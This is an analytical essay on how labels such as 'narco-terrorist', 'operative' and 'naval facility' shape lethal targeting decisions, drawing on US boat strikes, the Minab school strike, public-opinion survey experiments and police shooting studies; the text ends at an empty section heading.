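Since 2 September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs. The attacks had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year. Officials call the dead "narco-terrorists", a label that combines a crime with a type of enemy. In a notice to Congress about a month after the first strike, the administration asserted that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and called the people it had killed "unlawful combatants".

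The second label, "combatant", matters so much because it removes the arrest and trial that a suspected smuggler would otherwise face. The Coast Guard normally stops the boat, searches it and arrests the crew, and a court decides whether they are guilty. Smuggling cocaine does not make a person a combatant, so the label changes how a suspect is treated even if everybody agrees on what he was doing in the boat.

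In public, officials have claimed certainty about the people as well as the cargo. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote after a strike in early October 2025 that intelligence had confirmed "without a doubt" that those on board were narco-terrorists. But after a closed briefing later that month, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters that Pentagon officials had said they did not need to positively identify the individuals on a vessel before striking it. She said they also admitted that they could not have met the burden of proof to hold or try the survivors of one strike. Jacobs opposes the campaign and nobody has published a transcript, but she spoke under her own name about a briefing she attended.

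Press accounts citing unnamed officials say a classified Justice Department opinion justifies the strikes partly by treating the boat and its drugs as the target, on the grounds that cartels use the profits to pay for violence. Under that reasoning, nobody has to find out who is on board. Southern Command's 2026 revision of its guidance likewise concerned the positive identification of vessels.

Survivors offer a rare chance to check such a label. Two men survived a strike on a semi-submersible on 16 October 2025. Trump called them terrorists and said they would be returned to Ecuador and Colombia for prosecution. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. He may still have been smuggling drugs, since a semi-submersible would be an unusual choice for any other purpose. But a government that believed it had captured an enemy fighter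 in an armed conflict would not normally send him home within days.

In November 2025 the Associated Press visited villages on Venezuela's Paria peninsula and pieced together the lives of several of the dead. They included a fisherman and a bus driver, and most had crewed drug boats only once or twice. Residents and relatives said the men had been running drugs but were not narco-terrorists or cartel leaders. This is the clearest support in the American record for the view that definitions are to blame, because even if surveillance had correctly identified each man as a smuggler, he would still have been labeled a combatant.

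Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, concluded on 31 October 2025 that the strikes violated international human rights law, because the US government had disclosed nothing showing that the people on board posed an imminent threat to anyone's life. His conclusion does not bind the United States. In January 2026, relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in one of the strikes sued in federal court in Massachusetts. The lawsuit may require the government to defend its labels before a judge.

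### Minab: a label that outlived its building

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account of how this happened. It puts the dead at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died.

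Commercial satellite images have established what happened to the building, but much less is known about what happened inside the US military. The Pentagon had not released its report by October 2026, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said it planned to wait until after the elections. Nearly everything in the right-hand column of this table comes from anonymous officials.

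| When | The site | The American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One compound with a Revolutionary Guard naval base | Military classification |
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up, watchtowers come down, the building gets its own entrances | Classification unchanged |
| 2017–2018 | Play area, football pitch and brightly painted walls | Classification unchanged |
| 2019 | Separate from the base | An analyst notes the changes in a system with no link to the target database |
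| Early 2026 | School in use | The old classification enters Maven; the site becomes a recommended first-day target |

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still labeled the school as military when it reached Central Command, whose officers then created the coordinates. The label's exact wording is uncertain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives it as a naval facility, but one source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, said the military had identified the building as a factory. Another source knew of an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether officers had confused it with the school.

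Each entry in the target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, said this entry was probably the responsibility of either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. A former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialists designate a building under layers of oversight, but the entry may then go unchecked until commanders consider a strike. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

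Yet staff seem to have reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's summary of earlier press reports. Senator Tim Kaine also wrote to Hegseth that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target (Kaine (2026)). If so, the reviewers presumably checked the entry against other entries rather than the building itself. Kaine asked what formal procedure exists for reviewing a target after an analyst has doubted it.

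The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a tool that did not feed the official database. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The correct finding therefore existed for almost seven years without being visible to a targeteer who opened the official file.

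### The warning that commanders overrode

In July 2026, three unnamed sources told CNN that the databases had warned users that some Iranian records were years old and needed checking, which makes the failure look less innocent. According to *CNN* (2026), a lengthy account of the report on the Greek site Sofokleous10, a senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could join the strike list. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen repeats from CNN's earlier story that two of the sources attributed the decision to approve such sites to "expediency".

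This counts against the simple remedy of printing the age of the evidence beside the label. Somebody had apparently tried roughly that, and it may have failed partly because the warning was so common. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts refreshed mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 of 1,000 sites carry the warning, and that the only three sites that have become schools or clinics are among those 600. The warning then raises the chance that a given site is civilian only from 0.3% to 0.5%. An officer who overrides it 600 times will be right 597 times and may come to think of it as a formality.

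According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, investigators found that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage of review. This is hard to reconcile with the warnings. The published accounts do not establish whether the later reviewers never saw the alert, or read it as a remark about paperwork and kept believing the label.

Other checks were optional. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command requested it. The Los Angeles Times reports that no one on the civilian-harm team looked at the site. Its sources blame staff cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning.

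### What Maven did, and the case for blaming people

The school's label came from its database record, and no published account attributes it to Maven's computer vision. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site into Maven Smart System with other potential targets and that it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists once took hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model inside the system, ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. No account has established whether it drafted one for the school.

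Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it is not clear why. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the intelligence was sound. But software that never checks whether a naval base has become a school is equally likely to raise no alert whether or not it has, so the absence of an alert is not evidence either way. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir built a feature that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target.

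In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) presents the argument of the software's defenders. Former military officials and others, most of them unnamed, told him that the compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list people compiled over decades. Human analysts missed the changes in the imagery or failed to enter them. An internet search would have found the school, and Albergotti argues that software that can process far more information probably would not have made the same mistake. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought human error was much more likely than a fault in new technology.

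An earlier strike gives this argument some support. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. These mistakes happened without machine learning, and the false label at Minab also predates Maven.

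But knowing who created the label does not explain why so many readers failed to correct it. Albergotti claimed in March that software would probably have caught the error, but nobody is known to have requested such a check, and he wrote before Bloomberg's sources described staff relying too much on Maven. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* divides the blame more plausibly. It argues that the software did not create the error, but may have given old target codes "a false aura of analytical confidence" if it passed them on without verifying them. Bloomberg's investigation supports half of this conjecture, since staff did trust the system too much, but no published evidence shows that an officer believed the label *because* it appeared in Maven.

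The view about euphemism fits Minab worst of the three. "Naval facility" is a plain description that had once been true, and the class was soundly defined, since a Revolutionary Guard naval base is a lawful target. Defenders of procedure can fairly point out that doctrine required somebody to verify the building's current use, and that one person checking a recent photograph would have been enough. The weakness in their argument is that every reviewer could assume another had already checked.

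Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure was. According to a Just Security analysis, a war crimes prosecution was unlikely, because the crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent and nobody in the chain appeared to have known about the school. Dereliction of duty under American military law was a more realistic charge. The analysis did not take account of CNN's report of the warnings, though knowing that a file is old is different from knowing that a base has become a school. In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The mission's findings are not binding.

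The military's damage assessment was also incomplete. Cohen's sources say that the first two stages, finished within a week, indicated American responsibility, but that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the imagery and other intelligence. A US official countered that the independent investigation had replaced it. Most of the dead were children, so nobody could record them as "enemy killed in action" by default. If the Guards' old building had become a repair shop staffed by men, officials might have had much less reason to re-examine the case.

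## Whether a target's label changes public support for a strike

The public also hears these labels, though it has no part in approving a strike. It heard "narco-terrorists" from American officials and "militants" from news reports on the drone war in Pakistan. The reporters did not visit the strike sites, according to a complaint published in The Intercept (2014). A voter who dislikes the killing of civilians might support a strike on ten unidentified men after hearing them called militants.

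Nobody can separate the effect of a word at Uruzgan or Minab from everything else that was happening. Survey researchers can isolate that effect, but only among people who will never have to order a strike.

### Testing one word at a time

Suppose researchers show 1,000 people the invented record of the man with a score of 0.70. Half of them, chosen at random, read a version that calls him an "operative", and the other half read one that calls him an "unidentified adult man". Everything else is identical, including the score and the two bystanders. Random assignment spreads hawks, pacifists and veterans about evenly between the two groups, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be responsible. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other approve the strike, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. With only 100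 people in each group, the margin would be about 14 points, and the same 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Much of the research cited on this question changes more than the target's label. Adding a third bystander to the description of a strike would introduce a new fact, and adding a sentence about the United Nations considering the strike illegal would introduce an argument.

A label can also be informative, since someone who knows only that officials call a man a terrorist has some reason to think he is dangerous. Both versions of the record therefore need to include the score. Readers who already know there is a 70% chance the man is an operative learn little more from the label, so if they still approve the strike more often, the wording has probably swayed them.

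### Polls that presume the target is a terrorist

American pollsters have usually described the targets of drone strikes as terrorists or suspected terrorists. NBC and the Wall Street Journal asked about killing "suspected members of Al Qaeda and other terrorists", and The Economist and YouGov asked about "high-level terrorism suspects". According to The Intercept, a 2015 Associated Press poll omitted the word "suspected" and asked about using drones to kill "people belonging to terrorist groups like al-Qaida", and 60% were in favour. The Intercept objected that this showed support for "a drone program that doesn't exist".

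The polls cannot show how much the label raised support. In the same year, 58% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they approved of drone strikes against "extremists", almost the same as the AP's figure for members of terrorist groups. The two labels may have the same effect, or some other difference between the polls may have hidden a difference in the labels' effects.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, published an experiment in 2014 that varied what Americans read about civilians and about the strikes' legal authority. She recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and summarised the results for Good Authority, a political science site. About 52% of the control group supported the strikes, compared with 29% of people who read that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists and 27% of people who read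 that strikes had often killed civilians. Doubts about whether American or international law authorised the strikes had no statistically significant effect.

Kreps produced the large 23-point fall by giving readers new information, not by changing a label. The group that read about unconfirmed targets learned that the strikes hit people who behave like terrorists, "for example, going to a meeting with community elders". That is a new fact, or at least a new allegation, and it makes the targets more sympathetic. The text still used the word "terrorists". Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties* quotes more of the wording, which told both groups that there might be "more civilian deaths than are actually reported". Since the two groups gave nearly the same answers, that shared warning may account for much of the fall in both.

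The law professor Charles Dunlap criticised the sample and the wording. Kreps and her co-author on later work, Geoffrey Wallace, replied in Just Security's *Public Opinion, International Law, and Drone Strikes*. They conceded that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger, more educated and more liberal than other Americans, but reweighting the answers to match a newer estimate of party loyalties left the effects about the same. Dunlap also objected to the claim that strikes "often" killed civilians. Kreps and Wallace answered that civilians made up about 7% of the dead even by the lower estimates, and that one could "quibble" over the adverb. But this experiment could not show whether people react differently to "often" and to "7%", which is itself a question about wording.

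### The same doubt in Italy, Poland and Germany

Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, came closer to isolating the effect of doubt about who the target is. In 2022 they surveyed 5,485 people: 1,678 and 1,585 in two Italian samples, 1,083 in Poland and 1,139 in Germany. Respondents read a mock news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, in which their own country was planning an attack, and then rated the plan from 1 (definitely should not go ahead) to 7 (definitely should).

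| What the story described | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Paratroopers will attack the bases | 3.77 |
| Drones will attack the bases | 4.00 |
| Drones, with no risk to the country's own troops | 4.06 |
| The same, but drone strikes have often killed civilians | about 3.5 |
| The same, but the targets "may not be confirmed terrorists" | about 3.6 |

The last two averages are estimates calculated from the effect sizes that Alparone and colleagues report as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). Mentioning civilian deaths had an effect of 0.27, and doubt about the targets had an effect of 0.23. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.1, so they fell by roughly 0.6 and 0.5 points, respectively. The article's text describes the first fall as more than one point, which does not match its own effect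 size, so the smaller figure is safer to use.

Alparone and colleagues left out Kreps's warning about unreported civilian deaths, and doubt about the targets still lowered support, though apparently by less than in her study. If attitudes follow a bell curve, her falls of 23 and 25 points correspond to a d of about 0.6 or 0.7, more than twice the European figures. The missing warning may explain part of the gap, but so may the different countries, dates and rating scales. Alparone and colleagues advise against comparing the numbers directly.

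The order in which respondents received information is the most useful part of the design for understanding target nominations. Every version opened with "terrorists" in Yemen, and every drone version described a plan to kill "al Qaeda leaders and militants". One group read only afterwards that these people might not be terrorists. This caveat lowered an average rating near the middle of the scale by about half a point, so respondents did not ignore it, but most of the support remained. They may have kept believing the initial, unqualified label, or they may have thought that people at an al-Qaeda base were worth attacking either way. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no version began with "unidentified men".

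The caveat had no significant effect in the first Italian sample, which included too many young people, and the researchers did not check whether respondents had understood what they read. The results also don't show that civilian deaths matter more to Europeans than doubt about the target, because with about 1,100 people in each group, the gap between 0.27 and 0.23 is well within sampling error.

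### Experiments that change the facts or the argument

Kreps and Wallace varied the argument in a better sample. They surveyed about 2,000 US adults in September 2013 and published the results in a journal in 2016. Some respondents read a claim about drone strikes that the researchers attributed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or a human rights group such as Human Rights Watch. The claim was about military effectiveness, other countries' sovereignty or the protection of civilians. They reported in OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes* that legal criticism from the United Nations or the human rights group lowered approval by 6–8%. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half that effect, and the government's own arguments barely changed approval.

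These effects are much smaller than those in Kreps's first experiment. One likely reason is that people discount a claim they know comes from a campaigner, whereas a sentence in the survey question looks like a fact. A machine nomination is more like the survey question, because "operative" appears on the screen without anyone's name attached. This reasoning is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their samples and in what people read.

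A critic writing for OpenGlobalRights objected that Kreps and Wallace had left out the danger to American troops, which might matter more to voters than law does. The European experiment suggests that reminders about this danger add little support. Respondents who read that drones would put none of their own soldiers at risk expected fewer military deaths, but their average rating of the plan rose only from 4.00 to 4.06.

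In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) examined whether drones make Americans more willing to use force at all. Their experiments, run through the polling firm YouGov, studied the weapon, the purpose of the attack and the harm to civilians. Alparone and colleagues took their Yemen story from this book, and the story's wording shows how hard it is to change only the weapon. In the paratrooper version, troops would "attack the militants and their leaders", while in the drone version, missiles would "kill" them, so readers who preferred drones might have been responding to the verb rather than the weapon.

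Other researchers have asked about civilian deaths. James Ron, Howard Lavine and Shannon Golden polled 3,000 US adults through YouGov and reported the results in another article for Good Authority. Almost two-thirds of their general sample agreed that the United States should not use airstrikes "if it means killing innocent civilians". Only 26% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 primaries agreed. Telling these voters that military leaders opposed such strikes increased their opposition by 12%, three times the effect of citing human rights organisations. The question called the civilians "innocent", and the researchers did not test a version without that word.

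Inkstick describes six dissertation experiments in which a researcher named Roblin found that support fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Public Opinion on Civilian Casualties in the War on Terror* describes a 2015 experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in which support for bombing a meeting of 20 Taliban leaders depended on the nationality of the 40 civilians in the same building. Respondents in these studies reacted to what happened and to whom, which they would have had good reason to do even if the wording were neutral.

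According to Peace Science Digest, researchers expected more human descriptions of civilian victims to reduce support for military action, but the descriptions added little to the public's general aversion to civilian deaths. This gives some reason to doubt that dehumanising language is to blame for public support for strikes. However, the survey had already described the victims as civilians, and a humanising description might have more effect when a person's status is still in doubt.

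### A target without a colour or a country

In February 2023 Paul Lushenko, Keith Carter and Srinjoy Bose tested how much of a target Americans need to see. They showed each participant a drone photograph of a person, overlaid with targeting data. A professional had edited the image to make the target's skin brown, black or white. A fourth version imitated a black-and-white infrared image, which shows no skin colour. The accompanying text placed the strike in Estonia, Peru or South Africa, or gave no location.

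Lushenko and his colleagues reported in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that neither the target's skin colour nor the choice of country explained support for drone strikes. Critics of drone warfare had argued that Americans accept strikes because the victims are darker-skinned people in poor countries. Participants with more racial resentment supported strikes more, whatever the target looked like. Whether people had details about the target and location made the largest difference. They were more likely to support the strike when they saw the sensor image and did not know where it was happening, and they largely disapproved when they had the details.

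This fits the idea of mechanistic dehumanisation, and the version without details resembles a nomination that gives little more than a man's category. But the infrared picture also looks more like real military footage, so participants may instead have trusted that somebody competent had already identified the target. A strike in Estonia, a NATO ally, or in Peru is also an odd proposal, which might put people off for reasons unrelated to the person in the photograph.

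Lushenko and his colleagues also argue that pollsters and officials overestimate support by calling targets "extremists" or "terrorists" without describing them further. They may be right, but they varied pictures and places, not those two words.

### Experiments on the word "terrorist"

The cleanest test of a label comes from *What Does the "Terrorist" Label Really Do?* (Baele, Sterck and colleagues, 2017), in which 481 participants each read one of three press articles about a street shooting. The articles were identical except that they called the gunman a "terrorist", a "shooter" or an "Islamist". Participants then answered questions about threats to security and about policy. Both "terrorist" and "Islamist" had what the researchers call "very strong effects" on people's perceptions and on the policies they preferred.

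The experiment's three groups of about 160 people are enough to detect strong effects, but the margin of error on a comparison between two groups is about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect of doubt in the European drone survey. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the label affects support than it is for any exact estimate of that effect's size.

A January 2020 experiment points in the same direction. Researchers writing for the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies had 1,012 people read about a fictional shooting labelled a "hate crime", a "terrorist attack" or a "mass shooting". The label changed people's emotional responses. The researchers suggest that "hate crime" may make racial violence seem less serious, because people associate terrorism, but not hate crime, with organised networks.

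In both experiments, the attacker had already shot people, so readers knew he was violent whatever the label. They could still infer something from the label about his motives and whether he might have accomplices, and it may be reasonable to prefer tougher security policies on that basis. The label matters much more in a target nomination, because it is often uncertain whether the man is violent.

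People also fill in facts that a story leaves out. In April 2016 two political scientists gave 1,198 Americans a fictional news story about a foiled shooting and varied the identity of the would-be attacker. The Monkey Cage's *Should Robert Bowers, the Pittsburgh synagogue shooting suspect, be called a terrorist?* (2018) reports that readers attributed motives to him that the story hadn't mentioned, and that they were more willing to call him a terrorist if he was an Islamist than if he was a white supremacist. If officers do something similar, the word "operative" could lead them to assume that a man carries weapons or takes orders, even though the file records only four visits to a building and a phone call.

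### What leads people to choose a label

Some well-known experiments instead test how an event's description affects the label people give it. Huff and Kertzer (2017; full study published in a journal in 2018), in *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, showed 1,400 US adults a series of incidents with randomly chosen details and asked whether each was terrorism. The type of attack mattered more than the death toll, so people were more likely to apply the label to a bombing that hurt nobody than to a shooting that killed two.

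The attacker's identity and motive mattered as well. Huff and Kertzer used the answers to predict how Americans would classify an incident like the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas:

| Description of the attacker | Predicted chance that a person calls it terrorism |
|---|---|
| History of mental illness | 35% |
| No clear motive | 48% |
| Wants to change policy | 66% |
| Wants to change policy and is Muslim | 73% |

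The percentages come from a statistical model, not a survey about Las Vegas, and they do not measure how the label affects support for force. They do explain how a label can gain more authority than its evidence deserves. The way someone describes an attacker's motives and religion partly determines what readers will call him, and a later reader who sees only the word "terrorist" cannot tell whether it was based on a bomb or on his religion. West, a psychologist at Goldsmiths in London, likewise found that participants more often identified a crime as terrorism when the perpetrator was Muslim, though his first experiment had only 60 participants.

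Answers about terrorists are also hard to interpret because, as Krause, Ozturan and Young (2024) point out, most researchers use the word in surveys without knowing how respondents define it. Two people who support killing "terrorists" may disagree about whether the word includes a group's accountant, but a poll will count them as agreeing.

### Nobody appears to have tested "operative"

As of October 2026, no published survey experiment appears to have kept the facts of a proposed strike the same while changing only whether the target is called a "military-age male", "militant" or "operative". This is surprising, because the test would be cheap and researchers have surveyed thousands of people about drones. It may be partly because researchers treat these words as background. Every participant in the European survey read both "terrorists" and "militants", so the researchers could not compare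 their effects.

The evidence on "terrorist" gives some reason to expect that milder labels also affect support, but their effect may be weaker, because "terrorist" is a moral accusation while "operative" sounds like a job description. *A Drone by Any Other Name*, a survey of 877 Mechanical Turk workers about civilian drones, found that support changed with the drones' purpose but not with the name used for them. This is weak evidence about labels for people, but it shows that a change of name does not always affect support.

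There is better evidence on why a label could matter. Dill, who studies public attitudes to the laws of war, found in experiments with 3,000 US citizens that participants preferred attacks on combatants to attacks on noncombatants. If people care about that distinction but cannot check it themselves, they have to rely on whoever supplies the label.

### Political permission and an officer's decision

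Public support affects strikes mainly through politics. Kreps argues that favourable polls help keep a drone programme going because leaders use them to judge the national mood and journalists report them as news. Michael Hayden, the former CIA director, has suggested that a president cannot sustain such a campaign for long without broad public support. If pollsters' labels inflate that support, a government may think it has more freedom to continue than voters would give it after hearing about the doubts. Lushenko, Carter and Bose think this has happened in the United States, but their experiment measured participants' views of a strike, not the effect of polls on officials.

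The appearance of outside control may reassure the public more than a label does. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* describes a March 2021 survey experiment in which people considered strikes more legitimate when the attacking country appeared to accept more outside control. An official seeking public approval could therefore emphasise the review process, even a poor one, instead of the target's guilt.

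None of these surveys measures what an officer would do with a nomination. Respondents answer a hypothetical question in a few minutes, and nobody dies or faces an inquiry because of their answer. They usually judge a policy or an attack on a whole base, while an officer decides about one man at a particular time, under rules that require evidence about him. Officers can also ask for the video, though some have only the summary.

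It is also unclear whether an officer or a member of the public would react more strongly to the same word. Training may teach an officer that "operative" can cover anyone from a bomb-maker to an accountant, which a member of the public is unlikely to know. But an officer who reads the word fifty times in a shift may stop noticing that it is a claim somebody needs to check.

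## Whether labels sway trained soldiers and police

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how much a few words from a dispatcher can change what a trained officer does. More than 300 serving police officers each heard a call describing a possible trespasser, then faced a large video screen with a laser gun. A man who fitted the description appeared and quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. The groups differed only in what the dispatcher added about the man, according to the university's summary, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020).

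| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man |
|---|---|
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| Nothing | 28% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

The man never had a gun, so every shot was a mistake. Taylor assigned the updates at random. If each group had about 100 officers, chance could explain a difference of 10 to 13 percentage points between two groups. The differences he observed were much larger.

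Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, in which people who are uncertain and short of time hold on to their first interpretation and look for signs that support it. He rejects the idea that officers always put their own safety first. The low figure in the phone group supports this view, since an officer who cared only about safety would have had little reason to relax when a dispatcher mentioned a phone.

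This evidence is much closer to a target nomination than a survey of the public is, because armed professionals decided whether to shoot a man whom somebody else had already described. But it comes from policing, and the police officers had only a moment to decide and had reason to fear for their lives. An officer who reviews a nomination is usually safe and has more time, but may never see the man. A witness could also have seen a gun, whereas calling a man an "operative" is a conclusion about what he does.

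Taylor's experiment measures the wrongful shootings that a false warning causes. It does not measure whether an accurate warning might save lives, because none of the groups met a man who drew a gun.

False warnings have contributed to real shootings. In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018) describe the death of Tamir Rice in November 2014. The dispatcher had told the officer that a Black male on the swings was pointing a gun at people. The officer shot Rice within seconds of arriving. Rice was twelve and had been playing with an airsoft pistol. The director of a dispatch centre also told the researchers that callers sometimes invent a weapon to make the police come faster, so someone can be recorded as armed when no one saw a weapon.

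### How a warning could change the decision

A warning might make an officer already more inclined to shoot when the man appears, or it might make the phone look more like a gun. Percentages like Taylor's are consistent with either explanation. Johnson and colleagues tried to separate the two with the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to study quick choices between two options.

The model treats the decision as a running total of evidence. Each glimpse of the man pushes the total up, towards "shoot", or down, towards "don't shoot". The total is noisy, so it wanders. The officer holds fire if it falls to 0 and shoots if it rises to a threshold, a. It begins at a start point, z, somewhere between the two. The average direction and speed of its movement is the drift, v, which is negative when the evidence points away from shooting. A separate quantity covers the time an officer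 needs to take in the scene and move a finger. With the noise set to a standard size, the chance of a shot is:

P(shoot) = (1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va))

Suppose the man is holding a phone, the drift is −0.5 and the threshold is 2. An officer who starts halfway, at 1.0, shoots him 27% of the time. If a warning moves the starting point to 1.4, the officer shoots him 48% of the time, even though the man and the officer's view of him haven't changed.

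A warning could also produce the same 48% chance of a wrongful shot if the officer still starts at 1.0 but sees the phone as more gun-like, so that the drift weakens from −0.5 to −0.04. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by reaction times. Wrongful shots come sooner on average than correct decisions to hold fire if the start point is close to "shoot", but the two take equally long if it is halfway.

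The difference matters for protecting the man. One remedy is to make officers collect more evidence before they act, which raises the threshold in the model. The table shows the threshold doubled to 4, with the start point still either halfway or 0.4 above halfway.

| Effect of the warning | Wrongful shots, threshold 2 | Wrongful shots, threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 27% | 12% |
| Start point 0.4 closer to "shoot" | 48% | 19% |
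| Drift weakened to −0.04 | 48% | 46% |

Extra evidence corrects most of the error from a biased starting point, but it corrects very little if the warning affects how an officer interprets each new piece of evidence.

### What the warning changed in the laboratory

Johnson and colleagues showed police officers and students photographs of men holding either a handgun or a harmless object such as a wallet or soda can. Participants had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph they read a short message, such as "The suspect is an armed Black male." Half of the messages mentioned a weapon, and the rest gave only the man's race and sex. The man was armed 75% of the time when the message mentioned a weapon and 25% of the time when it didn't. Participants knew that the mention of a weapon was usually but not always correct.

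The researchers ran this test on 51 officers and 102 students, then repeated it with new groups. In the repeat, officers shot about 22% of unarmed men when the message had said the man was armed, compared with about 13% when it had mentioned no weapon. They failed to shoot about 15% of armed men when the message had said the man was armed, compared with about 25% when it had mentioned no weapon.

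The researchers had expected the word "armed" to move the start point towards shooting, but it moved the start point away from shooting for both officers and students in both rounds. The drift changed as they had predicted. A true warning made the evidence for a gun build up faster, and a false one weakened the evidence that the object was harmless. The moved start point in the worked example is therefore useful for learning the model, but it does not match these officers' results.

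Such an odd result could mean the model measures the start point badly. To check, Johnson and colleagues ran another experiment without messages and rewarded students with points. When the points favoured shooting, the start point moved towards "shoot", as it should. They suggest that a warning may lead people to stop exploring what the object is and start confirming what they have heard, which is close to Taylor's explanation.

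Taylor hopes that police forces will adopt tactics that give officers more time. If warnings act mainly on the drift, time alone may help less than he expects, because each new glimpse can seem to confirm the warning. But the false warnings in the photograph task did not erase the drift, and most participants still recognised a harmless object. Time also lets an officer move behind cover or get better evidence from a clearer view.

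Advance information also helped the students. Those who received no message shot about 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed white men. When a message accurately gave the man's race beforehand, the racial bias in their errors disappeared, perhaps because they had time to control their first association. The officers showed no significant racial bias in whom they shot, with or without a message.

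### When it is reasonable to act on a label

An officer who ignored a reliable warning about a gun would be reckless, so the gap between Taylor's groups does not by itself show poor judgment. It would do so only if officers reacted more strongly to the warning than its reliability justified.

In the worked example, an officer who wants to be equally sure before every decision should move the start point from 1.0 to 1.4 if about 60% of the men who prompt such a warning are armed. Suppose the drift for an armed man is +0.5, the mirror image of the drift for a man with a phone. The move then raises the chance of shooting an armed man from 73% to 87%, and of shooting an unarmed man from 27% to 48%. The overall error rate stays at 27%, and the officer decides sooner. If the warning carries no information and only half of the men are armed, the same move raises the error rate to about 30%. The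 officer behaves the same way in both cases, so whether the move is reasonable depends only on the dispatcher's accuracy.

In this simple model, a rational officer also counts the warning once, at the start. Officers who let it affect how they interpret each glimpse are counting it repeatedly, and they may not notice, because the object looks like a gun to them.

One of the student experiments allows a rough test of whether the warnings helped. Each of its 118 students did 160 trials with messages and 160 without, and half of the men in each set were armed. The numbers below are calculated from the error rates that Johnson and colleagues report.

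| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed men shot, out of 80 | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| Armed men not shot, out of 80 | 19.2 | 17.9 |

A warning that was right three times out of four hardly changed how many mistakes the students made, but it changed who suffered from them. When they received messages, students shot 29% of the unarmed men whom a message had called armed and 19% of the other unarmed men, so a falsely labeled man was about one and a half times as likely to be shot. An agency that looked only at the total number of mistakes would miss this harm.

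A machine nomination makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In the invented record, the label "operative" comes from the model's score of 0.70, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. An officer who treats the label as a second, equally strong piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 2.3 again, to about 5.4 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.84 even though the officer has learned nothing new.

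Officers who see the label but no score are harder to judge because they have to guess how often the system is right, as Taylor's officers had to guess how often the dispatcher was right. Nobody can call 62% an overreaction without knowing how often such reports of guns are correct.

### What soldiers make of "unknown"

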